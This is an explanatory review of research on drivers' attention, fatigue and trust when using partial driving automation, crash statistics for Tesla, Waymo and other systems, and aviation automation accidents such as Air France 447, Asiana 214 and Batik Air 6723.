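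Sunglasses and darkness make video hard to use, so researchers often lose data from night drives, when fatigue is most likely. Drivers also choose when to use automation, usually on easier roads, so a simple comparison with manual driving can be misleading.

Naturalistic studies are still rare. Of the 59 studies in the Department for Transport's review, 30 used real cars but only five were naturalistic. In most of the rest, participants drove under controlled conditions, often with a researcher present.

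### Where Tesla drivers look

MIT researchers have recorded owners of Tesla's Model S and Model X over nearly 500,000 miles, according to Electrek. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 occasions on which drivers chose to switch off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on a highway. Drivers looked away from the road for longer stretches when Autopilot was on. Most often they looked down or at the centre screen, and 22% of these glances lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving. They also made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, such as checking a mirror.

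CleanTechnica (2021) points out that this does not mean every driver becomes inattentive with Autopilot on, although some headlines implied that it did. A driver looking at the centre screen may be checking the map. The recordings also cover only the moments around a planned return to manual driving, which may not be typical of the rest of the trip.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, the same team studied 16 Tesla owners during longer periods of use. As soon as they engaged Autopilot, drivers looked down and at the centre screen more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both changes persisted until the drivers were about to switch Autopilot off. The drivers seem to have learned that Autopilot gave them time for other things, rather than to have experienced a vigilance decrement, in which attention declines gradually. If so, taking a break would not make them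 more attentive.

MIT's *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* reported a more reassuring result. It examined 18,928 occasions on which the driver or the system switched Autopilot off, and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. It concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they anticipated or responded to these situations in time. The two results are compatible, because a driver can look away often and still look back in time on nearly every occasion. But the sample would not include a hazard that the driver never noticed and that passed while Autopilot stayed on. Even if drivers had handled all 8,729 situations in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 2,900, which matters if drivers meet such situations every week.

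When the automation switches itself off, drivers may also have to work out what has happened. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 drivers in this position. They report that the drivers looked at the road for shorter periods and often switched their gaze between it and the instrument display. Drivers may therefore pay less attention to the road just as they become responsible for steering.

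### A month of learning the reminders

Tesla owners already have established habits. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how those habits form. Mueller works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. After 90 minutes of training, the drivers used the car as their own for a month and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

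Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. At the time of the study, the car detected their hands only by the force they applied to the wheel. If it detected no force, it displayed a small icon and a flashing blue light. After up to about 15 seconds it beeped, and if the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

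| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the beeps and lockouts but triggered more silent reminders. After a reminder, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car escalated its warnings. At 70 mph, a driver who waits for the beep can travel about 470 metres after the icon appears.

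The total number of reminders understates the change. A hand resting lightly on the wheel may not apply enough force for the car to detect, so many early reminders went to drivers who were following the rule. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders, compared with 43% in the fourth. If those shares apply to all reminders, the number that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. This is a rough estimate, because many recordings were unusable and some drivers triggered far more reminders than others.

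In the seconds around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger, rose by the same amount. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder but 56% during it, because many looked at the screen where it appeared.

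Four of the 14 drivers were locked out of Autopilot at least once, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Of the nine lockouts with usable video, eight began with a hand already on the wheel, so hand position alone was evidently a poor guide to whether a driver would respond. Three drivers tried to restart Autopilot after a lockout, sometimes within two seconds.

Mueller and colleagues argue that the falling number of escalations shows that strong safeguards can shape behaviour. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group using Autopilot without lockouts. It also examined behaviour only around reminders, so it could not measure how long drivers were distracted over whole trips.

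The problem probably extends beyond Tesla. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier studies of different drivers and systems in which people also tended to do more things unrelated to driving when using automation. They note that many other cars have similar reminders.

### Getting used to the automation or to the car

The drivers who borrowed a Tesla were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation. People may behave more carefully at first in a borrowed car full of cameras and relax after a week or two, whether or not the car steers itself. To separate the effect of getting used to the car from the effect of getting used to its automation, researchers need to record how the same people's manual driving changes.

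*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The researchers gave people with no experience of partial automation a Level 2 car for their commute and filmed them for six to eight weeks. The drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was more demanding. As they gained experience, they triggered more warnings and did more unrelated things at the wheel. However, the study did not detect a larger increase in unrelated activities with the automation on than in manual driving, so Strayer and colleagues doubt that overreliance directly caused the increase.

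The Department for Transport's review describes a 20-month naturalistic study by Dunn and colleagues, in which experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something besides driving when the automation was on as when they drove manually. Less experienced users tended to do this less with the automation on than when driving manually. These results fit the idea that people become distracted only after they have learned to trust the system.

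Dunn's result could arise partly because drivers who want to answer a message turn on the automation first. Suppose someone sent ten messages a week while driving before buying a car with partial automation, and still sends ten, but eight of them with the automation on. Texting would be associated with automation in the recordings even though the driver texts no more than before. This could be safer than sending all ten while steering by hand. To find out whether automation increases distraction, researchers could disable it in randomly chosen weeks and compare each driver's total distraction with and without it.

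### Conflicting results on workload and engagement

Studies of workload disagree about whether supervising a partially automated car is easier than driving manually. The Department for Transport's review groups their results as follows.

| Workload with partial automation | Studies | How researchers mostly measured it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3 | Objectively, for example by reaction time or brain activity | Two on the road, one in a simulator |
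| Lower | 4 | Drivers' own ratings | Two on the road, two in simulators |
| Little or no difference | 7 | Objectively | All on the road |

In a study by Stapel and colleagues, which appears in two rows, drivers who had used automation before rated their workload as lower with it on, while newcomers rated theirs about the same. An objective measure of workload rose in both groups. Monitoring the automation may take effort that drivers do not notice. If so, a driver who finds the automation relaxing may not be free to think about something else.

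The review also describes a study by McDonnell, who co-wrote the Utah report, and colleagues, in which six weeks of practice reduced workload on a straight highway but not on a curved mountain road. Many studies in the review were small, and it found no reported calculations of whether they had enough participants to detect a real difference. Some of the seven findings of little or no difference may therefore have missed a real difference.

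Experience may explain much of the disagreement over engagement, or how involved drivers remain in driving and monitoring. The studies that found no loss of engagement all tested first-time users on real roads, and new users have good reason to watch closely on a busy highway. The Utah experiment tested drivers before and after six to eight weeks of commuting. In the first test, they paid more attention to the road with automation than without it. In the second, they paid less attention than before when using automation on the simpler of two highway sections. Researchers would have missed this decline if they had tested the drivers only on the first day. However, the drivers' brain recordings showed no such decline, so the evidence is mixed even within this study.

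### What drivers understand and trust

Using a system does not necessarily teach people its limits. The Department for Transport describes a survey of more than 700 people in which only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About a fifth wrongly thought they could take their hands off the wheel while using it. In two of the review's studies, owners of Level 2 cars knew no more about the systems than other people did, perhaps because few people read long manuals.

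Drivers' trust usually rises with experience, but it does not always become better calibrated. In one survey, Tesla drivers who had used Autopilot for longer trusted it more than its abilities warranted. In another study, people trusted a Level 2 car less to cope with rain, darkness or an animal on the road after driving it on real roads, even though they had not met all of these conditions. They apparently learned from the situations they did meet that the system had limits.

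Kim, Song and Doerzaph found that nearly 60% of safety-critical events in their naturalistic data involved using automation in ways its designers did not intend, such as while texting, in fog or on residential streets. This figure alone does not show how dangerous misuse is, because that also depends on how much of their driving time drivers spend misusing the automation. If they misused it 60% of the time, the rate of such events would be about the same during misuse as during proper use, but if they misused it 10% of the time, the rate would be about 13.5 times as high during misuse.

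The Department for Transport also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on existing Level 2 research when they regulate newer systems that can start manoeuvres themselves. Drivers who decide to change lanes have a reason to check their mirrors first, but when the system starts the lane change, they have to notice that the car is about to move, check whether the manoeuvre is safe and stop it if necessary. Drivers who already check their mirrors less with the automation on could find this difficult, although a clear warning before each manoeuvre might help them.

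Partial automation systems are already reaching drivers, although few studies have tested them on public roads. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Europe relied on safety documents that Tesla asked to keep confidential when it approved the company's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that can change lanes and obey traffic signals.

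### Drowsiness in real use

The Department for Transport describes an experiment on a Swedish motorway in which Ahlström and colleagues found that partial automation had little or no effect on sleepiness during the day, but made already tired drivers sleepier at night. This supports the idea that supervising a car unmasks sleepiness that active driving would have suppressed. It also suggests that automation is a poor remedy for a driver who is short of sleep, even if it keeps the car in its lane.

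Naturalistic studies have produced conflicting results on whether drivers are drowsier when using partial automation. Dunn and colleagues found more drowsiness with the automation on, but drivers may have switched it on because they were already tired. The Utah team found no difference in fatigue between partially automated and manual driving. Their participants were commuting, and many commutes may be too short or too early in the evening to reveal a problem that appears on long night drives. Another study also found no difference, but its 16 participants drove for only ten minutes at a time.

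Tesla has nevertheless presented automation as a way for tired drivers to stay attentive. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, cites a report in the magazine WIRED that some Teslas displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). The Swedish results give some reason to expect the opposite effect at night.

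### Videos of sleeping Tesla drivers

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). NBC also found 13 cases in which people were fined for dangerous use of the cars' partial automation, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026). In November, police in Ottawa charged a Tesla driver with sleeping at the wheel, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

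Dozens of videos, together with police cases, establish that people sleep in moving Teslas and that the cars' safeguards do not always prevent it. Individual videos can mislead, however. InsideEVs reports that the driver in one viral clip insisted that their eyes had been open. Carscoops reports that in another clip it was unclear whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

Videos of drivers who appear to be asleep don't show how often drivers fall asleep while using partial automation. A video appears online only if someone sees the driver, films them and posts it. The Star's *Sleeping at 104.6kph?* (2025) describes a woman who seemed to be dozing with her head on a pillow in Oakland, California. It was two in the afternoon, and a collision had slowed the traffic, so people in the surrounding cars had time to take out their phones. Nobody is likely to film a driver asleep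 on an empty highway at 3 am. If one episode in 100 leads to a posted video, the 17 videos from 2026 represent about 1,700 episodes; if one in 10,000 does, they represent about 170,000. The number of videos could also rise just because more people own Teslas or know to look for sleeping drivers.

In a survey cited by the Department for Transport, 1% of 1,137 users of Level 2 cars, or about 11 people, said they slept at least occasionally while using the automation. Some people would hide such behaviour, and others may not have known they had nodded off. The survey also counted people, not episodes or miles, so the missing rate can't be calculated from it either.

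Tesla may be able to provide better figures, since its newer cars monitor drivers with a cabin camera. Krishnamoorthi asked American regulators what information the company had given them about how often drivers sleep or otherwise stop paying attention. Such records would still exclude drivers who fool the camera, for example with sunglasses.

Even an accurate rate of sleeping among drivers using partial automation would need to be compared with the rate in manual driving. Someone who falls asleep while steering by hand usually drifts out of the lane within seconds, so bystanders have little chance to film them. Partial automation can keep a car in its lane for miles while the driver sleeps, so it could lead to many more videos of sleeping drivers even if drivers fell asleep no more often. It could also prevent some crashes while allowing others.

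## Crash statistics for partly and fully automated cars

Crash records show only the net effect of partial automation, which can prevent crashes but can also lead to them when drivers rely on it too much. If a system prevented 100 crashes and drivers who had stopped watching the road caused another 100, the total would be the same as without the system. To calculate a crash rate, researchers also need to know how many miles people drove with the automation on, and usually only the manufacturer has that figure.

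### Insurers' studies

Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking too, which works whether or not the automation is on. To isolate the effect of partial automation, researchers have to compare cars that have both with cars that have only the braking. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the IIHS's sister organisation, made this comparison in 2021 using insurance claims for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis.

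According to IIHS (2024), forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were associated with 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles among the Nissans and 13% fewer among the BMWs and Minis. BMWs and Minis that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Neither Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, nor BMW's, Driving Assistant Plus, was associated with a further statistically significant reduction. An earlier HLDI bulletin, by contrast, had reported early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes.

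Insurance claims don't record the type of road or whether the automation was on. Many come from low-speed bumps, which could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. These are the results for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist:

| Type of crash | Compared with Rogues that had only | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
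|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Automatic emergency braking | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The reductions in crashes were larger on slow roads, where drivers would seldom switch on ProPILOT Assist, than on highways, so something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the reductions. Headlights may be one factor, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and on highways in the dark the reduction in lane departure crashes grew to 43%. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to these crashes. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

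These studies don't show that overreliance is harmless either. If a fifth of a car's crashes normally happened on stretches where its owner would use partial automation, and overreliance made those crashes 25% more common, the car's total would rise by only 5%. A difference in headlights could easily hide that increase. The studies also covered early systems. Newer ones may prevent more crashes, but drivers may also trust them more.

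The evidence for emergency braking and other crash avoidance features is stronger. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of 2015–23 Mazdas, in which claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with automatic emergency braking alone and 39% lower with the fullest package. Some of that improvement probably came from better versions of the emergency braking system, since the fuller packages were on newer cars.

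In the Mazda study, adding a feature meant to detect tired or distracted drivers did not further reduce claims. The feature becomes active only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may have issued too few warnings to affect the total. The warnings could still help the drivers who receive them.

### The US crash reporting order

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes. For a Level 2 car, they must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these applies:

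- someone died
- someone went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away

The 30-second window matters because drivers often take over just before a crash. A separate part of the order covers Levels 3 to 5.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can turn the counts into crash rates. A company with 100 reports might have safer cars than one with 10 if its customers drive 20 times as many miles with the automation on. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on, but NHTSA has not done so.

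The counts are also incomplete, because a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the fatal Mach-E crash in Texas nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data did not include airbag deployments.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, although more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers had lane centring and adaptive cruise control. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted. Its high count may therefore partly reflect how well it detects crashes, and a carmaker with few reports may not know about most of its own crashes. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that the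 database probably undercounts Level 2 crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers automatically of reportable crashes.

The public may learn little about a crash even when it is reported. In a letter to NHTSA, two US senators complain that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts the details of its crashes (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records show the automation was engaged, but that the redactions make it hard to learn what part it played.

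### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla knows how far its customers drive with automation on, and it has published crash rates for years. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) gives rates of 0.18 crashes per million miles with Autopilot, 0.31 with Full Self-Driving (FSD) off the highway, 0.68 for Teslas using neither, and 1.53 for the average American vehicle. Hareyan, a writer for Torque News, reports that Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against a national average of one per 702,000, which would make Autopilot about nine times safer. In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on in the US and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

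The Autopilot figures come mostly from highways, whereas the national average includes city streets, where crashes are more common per mile. If a share $m$ of a fleet's miles is on motorways, its overall crash rate is

$$R = m\,r_{\text{motorway}} + (1-m)\,r_{\text{city}}$$

This hypothetical example compares two fleets that each drive 100 million miles. The assisted cars have a 20% higher crash rate on both types of road.

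| | Assisted cars | Manually driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
| Motorway crashes | 54 (0.6 per million miles) | 15 (0.5 per million miles) |
| City miles | 10 million | 70 million |
| City crashes | 24 (2.4 per million miles) | 140 (2.0 per million miles) |
| All crashes | 78 (0.78 per million miles) | 155 (1.55 per million miles) |

The assisted cars look twice as safe overall, but they are more dangerous on every road. If they drove the same mix of roads as the manual cars, they would have 186 crashes instead of 78. The example shows only that Autopilot's overall crash rate isn't enough to determine whether it is dangerous.

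Road type can't explain the low 2023 rate for FSD, because those miles were not on highways. Car age might explain some of it. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* points out that the average American car in Tesla's comparison is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Tesla also publishes a rate for its own cars "without active safety", but these are Teslas from before 2014, not new ones with the features turned off. Drivers' ages could matter too, because teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged people and probably few of them drive new Teslas.

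In their letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, the senators raise three more objections. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with crashes nationwide in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, not the 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. And if a crash destroys the car's transmitter, Tesla may receive no data about it, so some of the worst crashes could be missing. All three would make FSD look safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's could bias the national average in either direction.

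Tesla's best evidence comes from comparing its cars with each other. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence on FSD, cars using it had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. EVwire, an electric vehicle news site, gives the reductions for 2025 as 45% on highways, 69% on main roads, 50% on urban roads and 40% on local streets. Comparing similar cars on similar roads removes much of the distortion caused by differences in road mix and car age.

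Drivers still choose when to use FSD, though, and may drive the hardest miles manually. The five-second rule could also distort both sides of this comparison. If a driver takes control six seconds before a collision, the crash is left out of FSD's record and may count as a manual one instead.

EVwire reports that the same data show a 67% reduction in driver fatigue with FSD on. In the Swedish motorway experiment, by contrast, partial automation made tired drivers sleepier at night. Drivers' choices could explain some of the reduction too, for example if they use FSD more on daytime trips.

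Tesla's and Cicchino's results could both be correct. FSD can do much more than a 2017 Nissan system, and Tesla compares miles driven with the system on and off, while Cicchino compared cars with and without a system. If Tesla's reductions are roughly right, FSD and its driver together prevent more crashes than overreliance causes. Some drivers could still be crashing because they stopped watching the road, but those crashes can't be identified from the overall rate.

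### Waymo's driverless cars

A Waymo taxi has no driver who could rely too much on its automation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo gives the rates as 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, which works out to about 180 crashes over that distance instead of more than 1,000.

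Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It then raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed, for which Waymo makes no such adjustment, were also 82% less common.

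This method avoids several of the objections to Tesla's national comparison. The newness of Waymo's cars doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between them and human-driven cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims covering 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

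Waymo's comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or half asleep. That average is suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but sober, attentive drivers would crash less often. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, but it reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death.

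Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared robotaxis with human drivers for the IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes. They therefore read the descriptions of robotaxi crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

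Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

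Outside experts have more doubts about the future than about these results. Teoh and colleagues think that reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow, and Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still sees too little credible claims data to price automated miles differently from human ones. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not describe today's cars.

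Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says neither incident caused an injury or collision. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure.

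### Driverless crash rates and human monitors

On the city streets where it operates, Waymo's automation appears to fail rarely enough to be safer than a human driver, even though nobody in the car can correct its mistakes. This doesn't mean that drivers can safely stop watching the road in a Level 2 car. Tesla's crash rates with FSD on are for the system and its driver together, so they don't show how many crashes the driver prevented. The contrast between Waymo's large reduction and Cicchino's results also doesn't show that human monitors are the problem, because Waymo's cars have different sensors and software, and the company decides where they drive.

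Waymo's figures also can't show whether adding a human monitor would make its cars safer still. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers considered serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while a person was supervising. To compare supervised and driverless operation, researchers would need the number of supervised miles and would have to allow for the possibility that Waymo uses supervisors on harder roads or with newer software. People are also still involved in driverless operation, because remote staff can advise a car that meets an unusual situation.

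Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. They would probably notice a closed construction zone, which is visible from a distance. A sudden steering failure at 65 mph would be much harder to handle, even for a trained monitor.

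## Aircraft accident and incident investigations

Air accident investigators can often reconstruct much of what the person at the controls saw, believed and tried to do, which crash rates can't show. They can do this because an airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The recordings are good evidence of what the automation and the crew did, but investigators partly have to guess what the crew believed, based on what the crew said at the time and, if they survived, in later interviews.

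### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

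| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What the automation did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost their usual protection against stalling | The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up sharply |
| 11 s | Messages listed the consequences of the fault, but none named airspeed as the cause | The other pilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the procedure for this fault |
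| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovered | The pilot flying had lowered the nose a little at his colleague's request, but the aircraft kept climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound, and continued for 54 seconds | The pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again |
| 1 min 37 s | The stall warning was about to stop, because the measured speeds had become invalid | The captain returned to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
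| 4 min 23 s | | The aircraft hit the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying mostly did the opposite, and none of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. BEA thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The aircraft's shaking and the noise of the air could have suggested this, and at one point he said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust to idle. The flight director's display had also reappeared and was showing a command to climb.

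The design of the stall warning made matters worse. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings they needed to detect a stall, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up, which silenced it, though the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by then.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about takeovers much better than it fits a failure of monitoring, because the co-pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The automation had flown for hours and then returned control in conditions that neither co-pilot had practised. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it did not include the stream of messages they received over the Atlantic. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high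 altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small.

BEA could not assess the pilots' fatigue because it had no information about how they had slept during their three days in Rio. The cockpit recording contained no signs of drowsiness, although the co-pilot who replaced the captain said he had "dozed" during his break.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 307 people on board died. No mechanical fault explains the crash. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and the investigators' slides.

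| Point in the approach | What the automation did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 nautical miles out | The autopilot was on | The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to steepen the descent |
| Moments later | It started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot | He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle |
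| Immediately afterwards | The autothrottle changed to "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed | None of the three pilots watching noticed |
| 500 feet | The autothrottle stayed in hold | The speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots, with the engines still at idle. Airline rules required the crew to abandon the approach, but they continued |
| 200 feet | No change | The crew realised that they were low and slow |
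| Below 100 feet | No change | They tried to climb away at about 110 knots, too late |

In other modes, the autothrottle could restore a speed that had fallen too low. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that it would have brought the aircraft back to 137 knots if it had engaged. Boeing had made hold mode an exception so that pilots could adjust the thrust themselves without disconnecting the system. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain with only 33 hours on the 777. According to AOPA, Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, thought this pilot had relied on the aircraft for help it was not designed to provide.

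Trusting the autothrottle to hold the speed was reasonable in most modes but wrong in this one, which is another example of Lee and See's problem of specificity. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because the instructor beside him had 3,200 hours on the type and didn't notice the mode either. Other airlines told Sumwalt that their pilots also understood hold mode poorly. Cox replied that Boeing's large jets had used the same logic since the early 1980s. That record shows that pilots can fly safely with the logic, but they may have done so without understanding it.

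The crew also nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot already disconnected, the autothrottle would have started controlling speed again if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on, but this crew did it in an order that always left one on, according to NTSB slides.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it, according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB found fault with both the airline and the manufacturer. It attributed the poor monitoring to the pilots' expectations, high workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. No evidence could show how much each factor contributed. The pilot flying was making his first visual approach in a real 777 without the radio signal that normally guides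 the descent, and he told investigators he felt stressed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It was also 3:28 am in Seoul, where the flight had begun, so the crew were probably near the low point of their body clocks.

### Batik Air 6723

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of an Airbus A320 carrying 153 passengers in Indonesia were asleep at the same time for almost half an hour. The *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, states that the captain had slept for two hours the night before. The co-pilot, who was moving house and had month-old twins, had got about five hours of broken sleep. When they reported for duty at around 1:30 am, the co-pilot told the captain that he hadn't rested enough. The co-pilot napped for half an hour on the way to Kendari before they set off back to Jakarta.

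| Jakarta time | What happened on the return flight |
|---|---|
| 7:37 | The aircraft reached its cruising altitude. The captain asked to sleep, and the co-pilot agreed |
| 8:22 | The captain woke and offered to swap. The co-pilot declined, and the captain went back to sleep |
| 8:23 | To avoid bad weather, the co-pilot switched the autopilot from following the planned route to holding a heading he chose |
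| 8:43 | He acknowledged a controller's instruction and soon fell asleep. The autopilot held the last heading |
| 8:56 | The controller called and got no answer. Controllers and other pilots kept trying |
| 9:11 | The captain woke, saw that they were off course and woke the co-pilot |

The aircraft had strayed about 80 nautical miles (150 km) from its route, according to SKYbrary's *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*. The captain told the controller they had had a radio problem, and the flight landed normally.

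Every formal safeguard against fatigue failed. The pilots had been off duty for 35 and 53 hours, well above the legal minimum, but had not slept enough in that time. A nurse passed both as fit after checking their blood pressure and testing them for alcohol, neither of which reveals a lack of sleep. The cabin crew were supposed to check the cockpit every 30 minutes, but the airline had not specified how, and they counted a call over the interphone as a check. The last such call was 42 minutes before the captain woke. The flight also had no reliable way to make sure that the second pilot stayed awake, which European guidance on controlled rest requires.

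KNKT also blames the pilots' body clocks. It cites international guidance that night work moves the clock's low point to about 8:08 am, shortly before the co-pilot fell asleep. That explanation is doubtful because both pilots had slept at night earlier that week, so their clocks would have had little time to shift. The lack of sleep is enough to explain what happened.

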